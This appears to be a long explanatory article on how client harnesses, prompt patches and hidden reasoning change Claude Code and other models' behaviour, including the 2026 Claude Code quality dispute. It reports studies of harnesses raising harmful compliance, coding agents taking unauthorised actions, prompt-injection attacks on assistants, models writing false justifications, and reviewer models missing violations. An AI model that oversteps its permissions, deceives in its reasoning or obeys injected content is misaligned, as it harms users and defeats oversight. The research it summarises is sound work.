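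Claude Code adds "system reminders" to the conversation, including the contents of CLAUDE.md, notes about changed files and lists of available subagents. Most of these reminders still appear when a developer replaces the system prompt. Anthropic advises developers to explain them in the new prompt, so that Claude can tell they come from the application and not from the user.

It is less clear whether a custom prompt removes the default tools. Anthropic used to list them as lost under a custom prompt, but now writes on the same page that Claude still receives the description of Bash, the tool that runs commands. Replacing the prompt therefore seems to remove the general advice on using tools, but not necessarily the tools themselves. Separate command-line options control those.

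Output styles have become a closer substitute for patches over time. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a built-in style, Concise, that shortens Claude's messages without making its engineering work less thorough. roman01la's second replacement also treated the length of messages separately from the thoroughness of the work. Styles don't affect most subagents, because these have their own system prompts, but a patch can edit those prompts too. Anthropic offers a command-line option that adds text to subagents' prompts, but it works only in non-interactive mode, in which a script runs Claude Code without a conversation.

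For an ordinary user, the main advantage of a patch is precision. It can delete one sentence from a tool description, or change how the client summarises a long conversation, while keeping the rest of Anthropic's instructions. The official methods either add text or remove a large block, but they are documented and easier to undo. Claude Code has a safe mode that starts without CLAUDE.md, output styles and other customisations, so a user can check whether one of them is causing a problem. Safe mode would not restore a patched prompt, because the patched text is part of the program.

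All of these routes change the model's instructions, which are separate from the client's code for permission rules. Anthropic's Proactive style, for instance, tells Claude to start work without asking routine questions, but the user still gets the same permission prompts because the client's code determines which actions need approval. A prompt patch can lead the model to request more commands, but it doesn't by itself let more of them run without approval.

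### Replacing the whole client

A third-party harness replaces the permission code, prompts, tools and memory handling. OpenCode, Pi and OpenClaw do this quite differently.

OpenCode is an open-source coding client that works with models from many providers. It is the closest of the three to a direct substitute for Claude Code or Codex, with its own prompts and a similar range of tools. Users can allow each kind of action, require approval for it or forbid it. They can also switch to a planning mode that restricts changes to files.

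Pi, by Mario Zechner, is a minimal harness. At its release in late 2025, it gave the model a short system prompt and four tools: read a file, write a file, edit a file and run a command. The command tool can do most of what other harnesses provide through specialised tools. For example, the model can search a project by writing a search command. Pi had no built-in permission prompts, and Zechner left users to isolate the program if they wanted to limit what it could do.

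Suppose a user asks the same Claude model to fix a failing test in two clients, Claude Code and Pi. In Claude Code's standard permission mode, the model receives Anthropic's long tool descriptions, and the user must approve an edit before the client makes it. In Pi, the model has four tools, and the client makes the edit immediately. Because Pi doesn't ask for approval, the user may well describe the model as bolder there, even though it is the same model.

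OpenClaw, by Peter Steinberger, is a personal assistant built on Pi. It runs continuously on the user's computer and answers through messaging apps. Its memory consists of text files on that computer. The harness loads some of them into new conversations and lets the model search the others, so a preference the user mentioned weeks ago can affect today's answer. A coding client, by contrast, normally starts each session with little more than the project and the user's standing instructions.

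The harness also manages memory within a long session. When the context fills up, it selects what to summarise and instructs the model how to write the summary. If one harness keeps the error messages from an hour ago and another drops them, the same model will continue from different information.

Users can carry some of their setup from one client to another. Codex, OpenCode and Pi all read standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, and tweakcc includes a patch that adds support for this file to Claude Code. Permission settings don't transfer this way, because each harness has its own rules and code for applying them. A user who has set Claude Code never to delete files has to set that limit again in OpenCode. In a harness without such rules, the user has to rely on the operating system or a sandbox, which confines a program to part of the computer.

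## How much does a changed prompt or harness alter what the model does?

In April 2026, Anthropic found that two instructions about length in Claude Code's system prompt had probably made it worse at programming. The company had added them because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. They limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and the company released the change on April 16. It then ran more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, on a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instructions on April 20.

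Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size or specify whether 3% means percentage points. A company that tests many prompt lines on many evaluations will see some scores fall by chance, though chance is less likely to explain a drop in both models. Anthropic also blames the instructions only "in combination with other prompt changes", so their separate effect is uncertain, and it doesn't explain how they did harm. The model may use the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what it plans to do next, and 25 words may be too few for that.

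The episode gives some support to roman01la's suspicion of brevity instructions, although the passages in that patch were different. It also shows how hard such effects are to find, since Anthropic can test far more than any hobbyist and still missed this one for weeks.

### What the harness keeps between steps

Changing the harness had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

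The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching to compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in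 a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are each harness's best score, and they come from different reasoning effort settings. With both harnesses set to "high", the gap is 45 points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

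Scores from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to the server in encrypted blocks. A replacement client that drops this reasoning could make the same model much weaker on long tasks. The loss would probably be smaller in programming than in these games, because a coding model can reread the files it has changed.

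### Coding harnesses with the same model

The choice of programming harness usually affects how many tokens a model uses more than how many tasks it solves. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on the same 50 command-line tasks. They kept the system prompts nearly identical, so the harnesses differed mainly in their tools, the material they load in advance and how they retry. Success rates for a given model differed by at most 8 percentage points, and with 50 tasks most of those gaps could be chance. Yet Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.1 million in OpenCode, though some of that gap may reflect how each harness counts tokens.

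The larger *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Share of variance makes differences in a yes-or-no outcome look small. If two harnesses each handled half the runs and about half of all runs succeeded, a gap of 5 or 6 percentage points between their success rates would account for just 0.3%. Token use again depended on the combination of model and harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and twice that in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple research harness, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

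A more elaborate harness can also make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi with the simpler mini-swe-agent on 58 chains of coding tasks, using four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The model did worse than in mini-swe-agent in five of the twelve comparisons, by more than chance would easily explain, and better in none. GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests it should have left alone in 26% of chains in mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% in the other harnesses.

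The harness matters more when the model runs short of context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks. The first showed the model the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. The second configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 with a window of 20,480 tokens, and from 76 to 87 with 43,008 tokens. With 262,144 tokens, the two performed about the same (102 and 101).

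Lewis ran compressed open models on local machines, and the comparison harness simply stopped at the context limit. That is a weak baseline, because commercial clients compact the conversation and continue. The experiment still helps to explain why studies disagree, since good memory management adds little on tasks that fit comfortably in the context window.

Differences between harnesses appear larger on leaderboards. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 that vary by 20 points or more between harnesses. But these comparisons aren't controlled, and other settings may differ along with the harness.

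Adding instructions seems to do less than many users expect. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code and Codex real tasks from three projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file, and scored 288 runs. With the file, Claude's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri inspected the near misses and concluded that the models lacked engineering skill on those tasks, not facts about the project. With only 15 to 17 tasks per client, the study can't exclude an effect of several percentage points. It also tested project guides, and a demand for thoroughness like roman01la's might work differently.

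### Style and working habits

Many userscripts try to change the style of replies, but published tests of tone or reply length in modified clients are hard to find. A user can fairly easily check whether a length instruction works by counting the words in the replies. It is harder to tell how much the instruction reduces their quality, and Anthropic's length limit is the only case here in which anyone measured that.

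There is more evidence on how a model goes about its work. The AGENTS.md file in one of Khatri's projects includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without that warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With the file in the system prompt, the average fell to 2.44, and the runs took about a quarter less time. This was an exploratory finding on a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such reduction, but it is plausible that the warning led Claude to run the full suite less often.

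Vats and Golev also found that the harnesses failed in different ways. OpenHands finished with a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode never did. OpenCode more often ran out of time. A user who replaces a client may therefore see the same success rate but need to check the results differently.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, models that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, after controlling for harness, programming language and run length. A prompt that encourages a final test might therefore help, though tasks that are easy to test may also be easier to solve.

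### Harmful requests and unauthorised actions

A harness can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody tries to get round them. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 requests to make chemical compounds more harmful to four OpenAI models, first without a harness and then through five harnesses for scientific work. They counted a request as answered if any of three attempts produced a harmful reply. They also gave the models 50 difficult science questions. The results for GPT-5.2 include these:

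| Harness | Harmful requests answered | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 62% |
| STELLA | 2% | 76% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 68% |
| Biomni | 24% | 70% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 28% |

A user can't tell from a new harness's better answers whether the model still refuses harmful requests as often. STELLA improved the model's science answers without increasing harmful compliance. ChemToolAgent and Biomni improved the answers but increased harmful compliance, and DrugAgent also increased it while making the answers worse.

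The newest model in the study, GPT-6-Luna, showed no increase on these direct requests in any harness. But its rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30% under an attack that rewrites requests based on the model's earlier replies. Lee and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Switching off tools or memory in two of the harnesses made little difference. The researchers used GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, to judge the replies, so an independent check would be useful.

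*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller average effects for other kinds of safety behaviour. The study covered 60,112 scored answers from six models, and Gringras registered the analysis plan in advance. The benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three harness designs changed the average score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. This design often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which probably explains much of the fall.

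That average combined changes in opposite directions. In the question-splitting harness, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy and Llama 4, a Meta model, gained 18.8. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar split in a test of banking conduct rules. One model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer step checked its work and in 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, while another model's results barely changed across five harnesses.

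Harnesses also affect whether a model does things nobody asked for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 harmless scenarios with boundaries that a careful assistant should infer. In one, the user asks the model to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a company's production credentials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an unauthorised action in 27.7% of scenarios when run in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands.

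Qu and colleagues switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so these figures don't describe it with its default settings. OpenHands did well largely because it prompts the user before continuing. These prompts apparently did little to reduce task completion, since OpenHands had the highest completion rate of the four clients, averaged over three models.

Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting one passage of the prompt, a statement of what the user had consented to. In 76 paired scenarios, the deletion raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unauthorised actions in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. GLM-4.6's rate rose by 17.1 percentage points in those scenarios, but by only 2.6 points in a broader set that varied other features as well. The passage clearly mattered in some situations, but the size of its effect varied.

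The harness has a smaller effect on attacks that come through outside content. *ClawSafety* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three personal-assistant harnesses, including OpenClaw, against malicious web pages, emails and add-ons. Between 40.0% and 48.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the harness.

None of these experiments tested a userscript or a patched copy of a commercial client. They show that changes outside the model itself can alter its safety behaviour, sometimes drastically, but a tweakcc user can't predict from them how a particular edit will affect refusals.

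### Why impressions of a patch are weak evidence

Suppose a patch lowers the success rate from 70% to 67%, and a user tries 20 different tasks with each version. The original would solve more tasks in only about half of such trials, the patched version would solve more in about 35%, and the rest would be ties. So many users would sincerely report that the patch was an improvement.

The user also knows which version is running and has usually installed the patch hoping it will work, so they may find a reply thorough that would have seemed long-winded from the original client. Tasks differ from week to week, and enthusiasts are more likely to post about a patch than people who noticed no difference.

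The provider may change the product between a user's tests with and without a modification. In the weeks before it added the length limit, Anthropic also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning. It fixed the bug in a release on April 10. Someone who patched Claude Code on April 9, updated it two days later and reapplied the patch could easily have attributed the improvement from Anthropic's fix to the patch.

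User complaints still deserve attention. Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the faults, but Willison pointed out that the complaints had a basis in real problems. A large number of reports is a good reason to start a test, but it is weak evidence about the cause and even weaker evidence about the effect of one edited sentence.

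### How many tasks a test needs

The fall from 70% to 67% shows the scale of the problem. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With separate tasks for each version, the number of tasks per version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

The first bracket comes from the two error rates, the second is the random variation in the two success rates, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. The whole test takes about 7,520 runs. Because the difference is squared, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

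Running both versions on the same tasks removes much of the variation, because an easy task is easy for both. Only the tasks on which they disagree carry information about which is better. For a small difference, the number of tasks is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × share of tasks with different results ÷ 0.03².

Lewis reports that GPT-5.5's results differed between two harnesses on 12.4% of 500 tasks, which is a realistic value for that share. At that rate the test needs about 1,080 tasks, or 2,160 runs, less than a third of the earlier total. Of these tasks, about 83 would succeed only with the original and about 51 only with the patched version. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the disagreement ranged from 10% to 33%, so the test would need between 870 and 2,880 tasks.

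Few individuals can afford this, but detecting larger effects takes far fewer tasks. Khatri estimates that 120 to 200 tasks would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between ways of supplying project instructions.

### A fair test of a patch

The basic rule in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is to change one component and hold the rest fixed. To test a patch this way, the tester runs patched and unpatched copies of the same client version with the same model, reasoning effort, permissions and time limit. If the patched copy also gets extra retries, the tester can't tell whether the patch or the retries helped. The tester should first confirm that every replacement took effect, since a patch can fail without an obvious warning.

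Past work is a good source of test tasks if it comes with automatic tests that the model can't see. The tester should choose the tasks and the measure of success before looking at any results, and leave out tasks that the original always solves or always fails. A list that suits one client may not suit another. Khatri gave 15 tasks to both Claude Code and Codex, and on six of them just one of the two clients succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

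Each task should start from an identical copy of the project, and runs should alternate between the original and patched versions so that any change on the provider's servers affects both. Running the original twice also helps show how much results vary without the patch. If those two runs disagree on 10% of tasks, a similar disagreement between the original and patched versions is not evidence that the patch had an effect. Testing the unpatched version with the patch's instruction in CLAUDE.md could also show whether the patch was necessary.

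Automatic tests can score the code, but someone who doesn't know which version produced which reply should judge tone or readability. Refusals also need careful scoring, because searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" is unreliable. Gringras found that a keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The tester should then count gains and losses separately, along with tokens, time and any unrequested actions. If the versions disagree on only five tasks and the patch wins all five, the result is not decisive, because two equally good versions would produce a five-to-nothing split, in one direction or the other, once in 16 tests. Repeating each task helps to some extent. Khatri plays this down, but in his simulation, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%.

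Finding out which of the 11 replacements in a patch like roman01la's matter takes further rounds of testing, each with one passage restored to its original wording. Even if the patch passes, the result applies only to the model and client version tested.

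## Can users tell how much the model is reasoning?

Users of hosted assistants can tell only roughly how much a model reasons. They can choose a reasoning effort setting, and API customers can count the tokens they pay for, but the large providers no longer show the full reasoning text. In early 2026, Claude Code users searched their log files for an answer and accused Anthropic of cutting the model's reasoning and hiding the cut. Anthropic rejected part of the accusation and later found faults of its own, but these don't fit all of the users' evidence.

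### From the full text to a summary or nothing

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text in early 2025. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's server sent a summary, with the full text encrypted in a field called the signature, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). At first Anthropic expected to summarise only about 5% of reasoning texts, because the rest were short enough to show whole. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, no setting returns the full text. Developers can ask for a summary or an empty block, and the empty block is the default on Opus 4.7 and all the Claude 5 models.

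Anthropic says that leaving out the reasoning text lets the answer start sooner, and that encrypting it hinders distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* argues that a model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption keeps out of a shared or leaked transcript. Privacy is a weaker reason to hide the text from the account holder, since it came from their own conversation. The distillation argument still applies, because a distiller is also an account holder, and hindering distillation also protects Anthropic's business.

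OpenAI likewise sends Codex only a summary and an encrypted block, and Google returns reasoning as an unreadable block, according to Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked even an official evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, to process full reasoning text only with OpenAI's own models. The institute objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

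People who want the reasoning text often have practical uses for it. In the Hacker News thread about the Claude Code dispute, one user described stopping Claude when its reasoning headed in the wrong direction, and another ran a program that interrupted Claude whenever its reasoning included the word "pragmatic". A commenter in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* objected that users can't see whether hidden reasoning is going in circles at their expense.

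That discussion followed patrick's post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (2026). He had looked for Claude's reasoning in his local session logs and found a 600-character signature and no text. He could still log inputs, outputs and actions, but he warned readers not to promise anyone an audit trail of the reasoning from those files.

### Why length is a rough measure

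A different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, so a summary's length is a poor guide to how much Claude wrote. Some Claude models also write progress notes for the user between tool calls, and in summary mode a developer can't tell these notes from reasoning.

API customers can estimate how much the model reasoned from their bill, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning tokens whether it shows a summary or nothing. If a customer pays for 2,400 output tokens and the visible answer takes up 300, the model used about 2,100 for reasoning and any tool requests. Subscribers on a flat fee can't make this estimate because they aren't billed by the token.

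Even an exact count would record only how much text the model wrote. According to Anthropic, longer reasoning generally produces better output, but there are exceptions. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with effort set to "none" as with "low". A model that keeps reversing its plan also uses many tokens without making much progress.

The effort setting doesn't fix the amount of reasoning either. *The Thinking Dial*, a newsletter article from February 2026, lists five levels for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It adds that OpenAI has been quietly adjusting ChatGPT's default reasoning times since it introduced a selector in September 2025, so the same label may produce different amounts of reasoning from one month to the next. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", and with its adaptive thinking the model may skip reasoning altogether.

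### Why the text is an imperfect account of the answer

Even a user who could read all of a model's reasoning would not learn everything that influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, then checked whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

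These percentages may make the written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures.

Reading the reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In a simulated security exercise by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. With the full reasoning text added, it missed 51%. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other published tests, reasoning text helped a reviewing model find problems it missed when it had only the actions. Reasoning text can apparently distract a reviewer if it gives a plausible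 justification, but help if it candidly mentions the problem.

### The complaint about Claude Code

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She posted as StellarAccident, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that reporters linked the account to her through one of her LinkedIn posts.

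*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a report that Claude produced from the logs of a single engineer, benvanik. It covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Press reports credit the analysis to Laurenzo. TechRadar quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences, but she offered no comparable figures for them.

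| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Editing a file without reading it first can cause damage. In one recurring fault, Claude inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it.

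benvanik linked the decline to a change in what the logs contained. Until March 4, every reasoning block included readable text. On March 5, 1.5% of blocks came without it, on March 8 more than half did, and from March 12 all of them did. He argued that this rollout "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, and that Anthropic had cut the reasoning first and then hidden the cut.

### Estimating the length of missing text

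benvanik could still estimate the length of the hidden reasoning because each block kept its signature. Encryption conceals what a text says but usually not how long it is. His logs held 7,146 blocks with both readable text and a signature, and the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. He then estimated the text length of the other 10,725 blocks from their signatures. His published figures imply that he divided by about 2.65, so that a signature of 1,464 characters became an estimate of 553 characters of text.

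By this method, the median block was about 2,200 characters long from January 30 to February 8 and about 720 in late February, a drop of 67%. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after all the text had gone.

The method is probably good enough to detect a large change in the length of a typical block, but it is less good for measuring how much Claude reasoned about a task. The readable text in the longer blocks may itself have been a summary, so the character counts are not exact. Anthropic could also change what it stores in a signature, and after March 12 benvanik had no readable text to check his conversion against.

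The median can also fall when the total amount of reasoning doesn't, because adaptive thinking lets Claude reason between tool calls as well as at the start. If Claude writes 2,000 characters in four blocks of 500 instead of one block, the median falls by three-quarters. benvanik doesn't report the total per task. His baseline also covers only ten days and includes days before and after the release of Opus 4.6 on February 5, so part of the drop could be a difference between two models.

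### The limits of one engineer's logs

benvanik was changing how he worked at the same time. In February, he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. His percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period of the table and about 14,900 in the third. New projects may need fewer reads per edit, and a person who supervises ten sessions may interrupt them more often. Most of his January logs no longer existed, so he couldn't extend the baseline backwards.

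Counts from a script by benvanik are weaker evidence than they look. The script forces Claude to continue when it uses phrases such as "good stopping point", and it intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik wrote it in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't running yet. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

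benvanik also suspected that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Before the text disappeared, the median signature in the longest hour of the day was 2.6 times that in the shortest. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8. This increase depends on two early-morning hours with only 63 blocks between them. Without those hours, the later ratio is also 2.6, so the hourly figures are no evidence of rationing.

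These problems don't explain the whole pattern. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported another theory, that users had become accustomed to the model and noticed its flaws more. That could affect how often a person interrupts Claude, but it can't directly change how many files Claude reads before an edit.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on GitHub and repeated his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that withholding the reasoning text was a "UI-only change" that affected neither the reasoning nor its budget. According to him, it reduced delays because the server no longer had to prepare summaries, and users could turn the summaries back on. He also warned that a model analysing local transcripts might misclassify missing text as missing reasoning.

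He then named two changes that could have affected how much Claude reasoned. Adaptive thinking became the default on February 9, after the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 to medium, which he dated to March 3. He said that Claude Code had shown a dialog about the second change and let people opt out. At least one user in the thread, richardjennings, missed the dialog and estimated that he had lost a day's work because of the drop in quality.

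About five hours later, bcherny gave a less reassuring answer to another user, who had sent in five transcripts. The user's sessions had all requested high effort, so the default effort setting was not the cause. The turns in which Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another still got poor results.

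### What Anthropic found

In its April 23 postmortem, Anthropic identified three changes that had made Claude Code worse. One was the April 16 length-limit instruction, which came after benvanik's logs ended. The other two affected reasoning directly.

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium on March 4, a day later than Cherny's date. High effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared to freeze. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent on most tasks and much faster. Medium effort also made users' limits last longer. Anthropic later added notices to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff", on April 7.

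The second fault was a bug. Like Codex, Claude Code normally sends earlier reasoning back with each request. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour of inactivity, this copy was gone and the server had to process the whole conversation again, so on March 26 Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions idle that long.

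The program should have done this once per session, but after the first long pause it discarded all but the latest reasoning block on every turn. If Claude had kept an odd-looking line of code because another program depended on it, it might delete the line several turns later because the reason was no longer in its context. The bug also prevented the program from reusing the temporary copy, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

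### Comparing the dates

| Week beginning | Known change | File reads per edit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Opus 4.6 released | 6.3 |
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | 5.2 |
| February 16 | None | 2.8 |
| February 23 | None | 3.2 |
| March 2 | Default effort lowered; reasoning text starts to disappear | 2.5 |
| March 9 | No reasoning text from March 12 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | None | 1.7 |
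| March 23 | Reasoning-history bug introduced | 2.0 |
| March 30 | Bug continues; logs end on April 1 | 1.6 |

Anthropic confirmed the basic complaint that Claude Code had got worse for some users in March and early April. It didn't say how much worse, apart from describing the effect of medium effort as slight.

More than four-fifths of the decline in benvanik's own figures came before Anthropic withheld any text, which contradicts the claim that withholding it caused the decline. Reads per edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 by the week of February 16, when every block still had readable text, and later fell to 2.0. This fits Cherny's account of a display change, though nobody outside Anthropic has verified his account. Anthropic also says a change in how it displays reasoning "suppressed" the history bug in most command-line sessions, so its testers missed the bug. If this was the change Cherny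 described, it affected more than the display.

Cherny's warning about missing text doesn't explain the results either. benvanik estimated reasoning length from signatures, which remained in the logs, and the largest drop came while the logs still contained the text. His counts of file reads and edits didn't use reasoning text.

The cause of the February decline is still unknown. The lower effort setting and the history bug both came too late to explain it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the reported symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, but the dates match much less well. Adaptive thinking became the default at about the right time, and Cherny conceded that it would have affected the length of reasoning, but Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list it as a cause. benvanik later claimed he had been running at maximum effort with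 adaptive thinking off. If so, neither default should have affected him in that period, though his report doesn't record those settings.

There is also no proof that Anthropic hid the text to conceal a cut, but hiding it did make a change in reasoning harder for users to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic told Axios that lowering effort had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. Lower effort does save computing power, however, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

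Anthropic says its API and inference layer, the servers that run the models, were unaffected. This is plausible for the faults it identified, because Claude Code set the effort level and sent the instruction to discard old reasoning. A developer whose own program did neither would have avoided both problems. Anthropic's claim is harder to reconcile with Cherny's suspicion about adaptive thinking, which API customers can also use. But he described an early finding, and Anthropic hasn't published the outcome of that investigation.

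The company also says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and there is no evidence that it altered the models themselves. But on March 4 it knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers from Claude Code in exchange for speed, which made the assistant less capable for subscribers who kept the default setting.

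## What hidden instructions and model switches have users found?

Users have been better at finding hidden instructions and model switches than at measuring hidden reasoning. Between September 2025 and November 2026, they found a reminder that Anthropic adds to long Claude conversations, a router that moved some ChatGPT users to a different model, and a rule in Claude Code against copying games. The companies confirmed that all three existed.

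It is harder to decide which of these findings reveal a gap between what a provider advertises and what it runs. A gap here means a difference between a specific public statement and what the provider ran while that statement was in effect. For example, a provider creates a gap if it promises to publish every instruction but withholds one. If the provider never said anything on the subject, the user has found an undisclosed detail rather than a gap.

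### What the published prompts cover

Anthropic pledged to publish the default system prompts for its Claude apps and to log changes to them, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The pledge covers the default prompts, which may not be the full instructions in every Claude chat.

Anthropic promises much less in the current introduction to its *System prompts*. For each current model, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses elsewhere, including in chats with web search on. This falls short of the pledge as Tech.co described it, since web search is a common use. But Anthropic now states this limit, so an unpublished prompt sentence in a chat with web search on doesn't contradict its current claims.

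Claude also receives more than the core prompt. In April 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) listed 23 tools that Claude had named in one of Willison's chats, including tools for weather, sports results and recipes.

### The long conversation reminder

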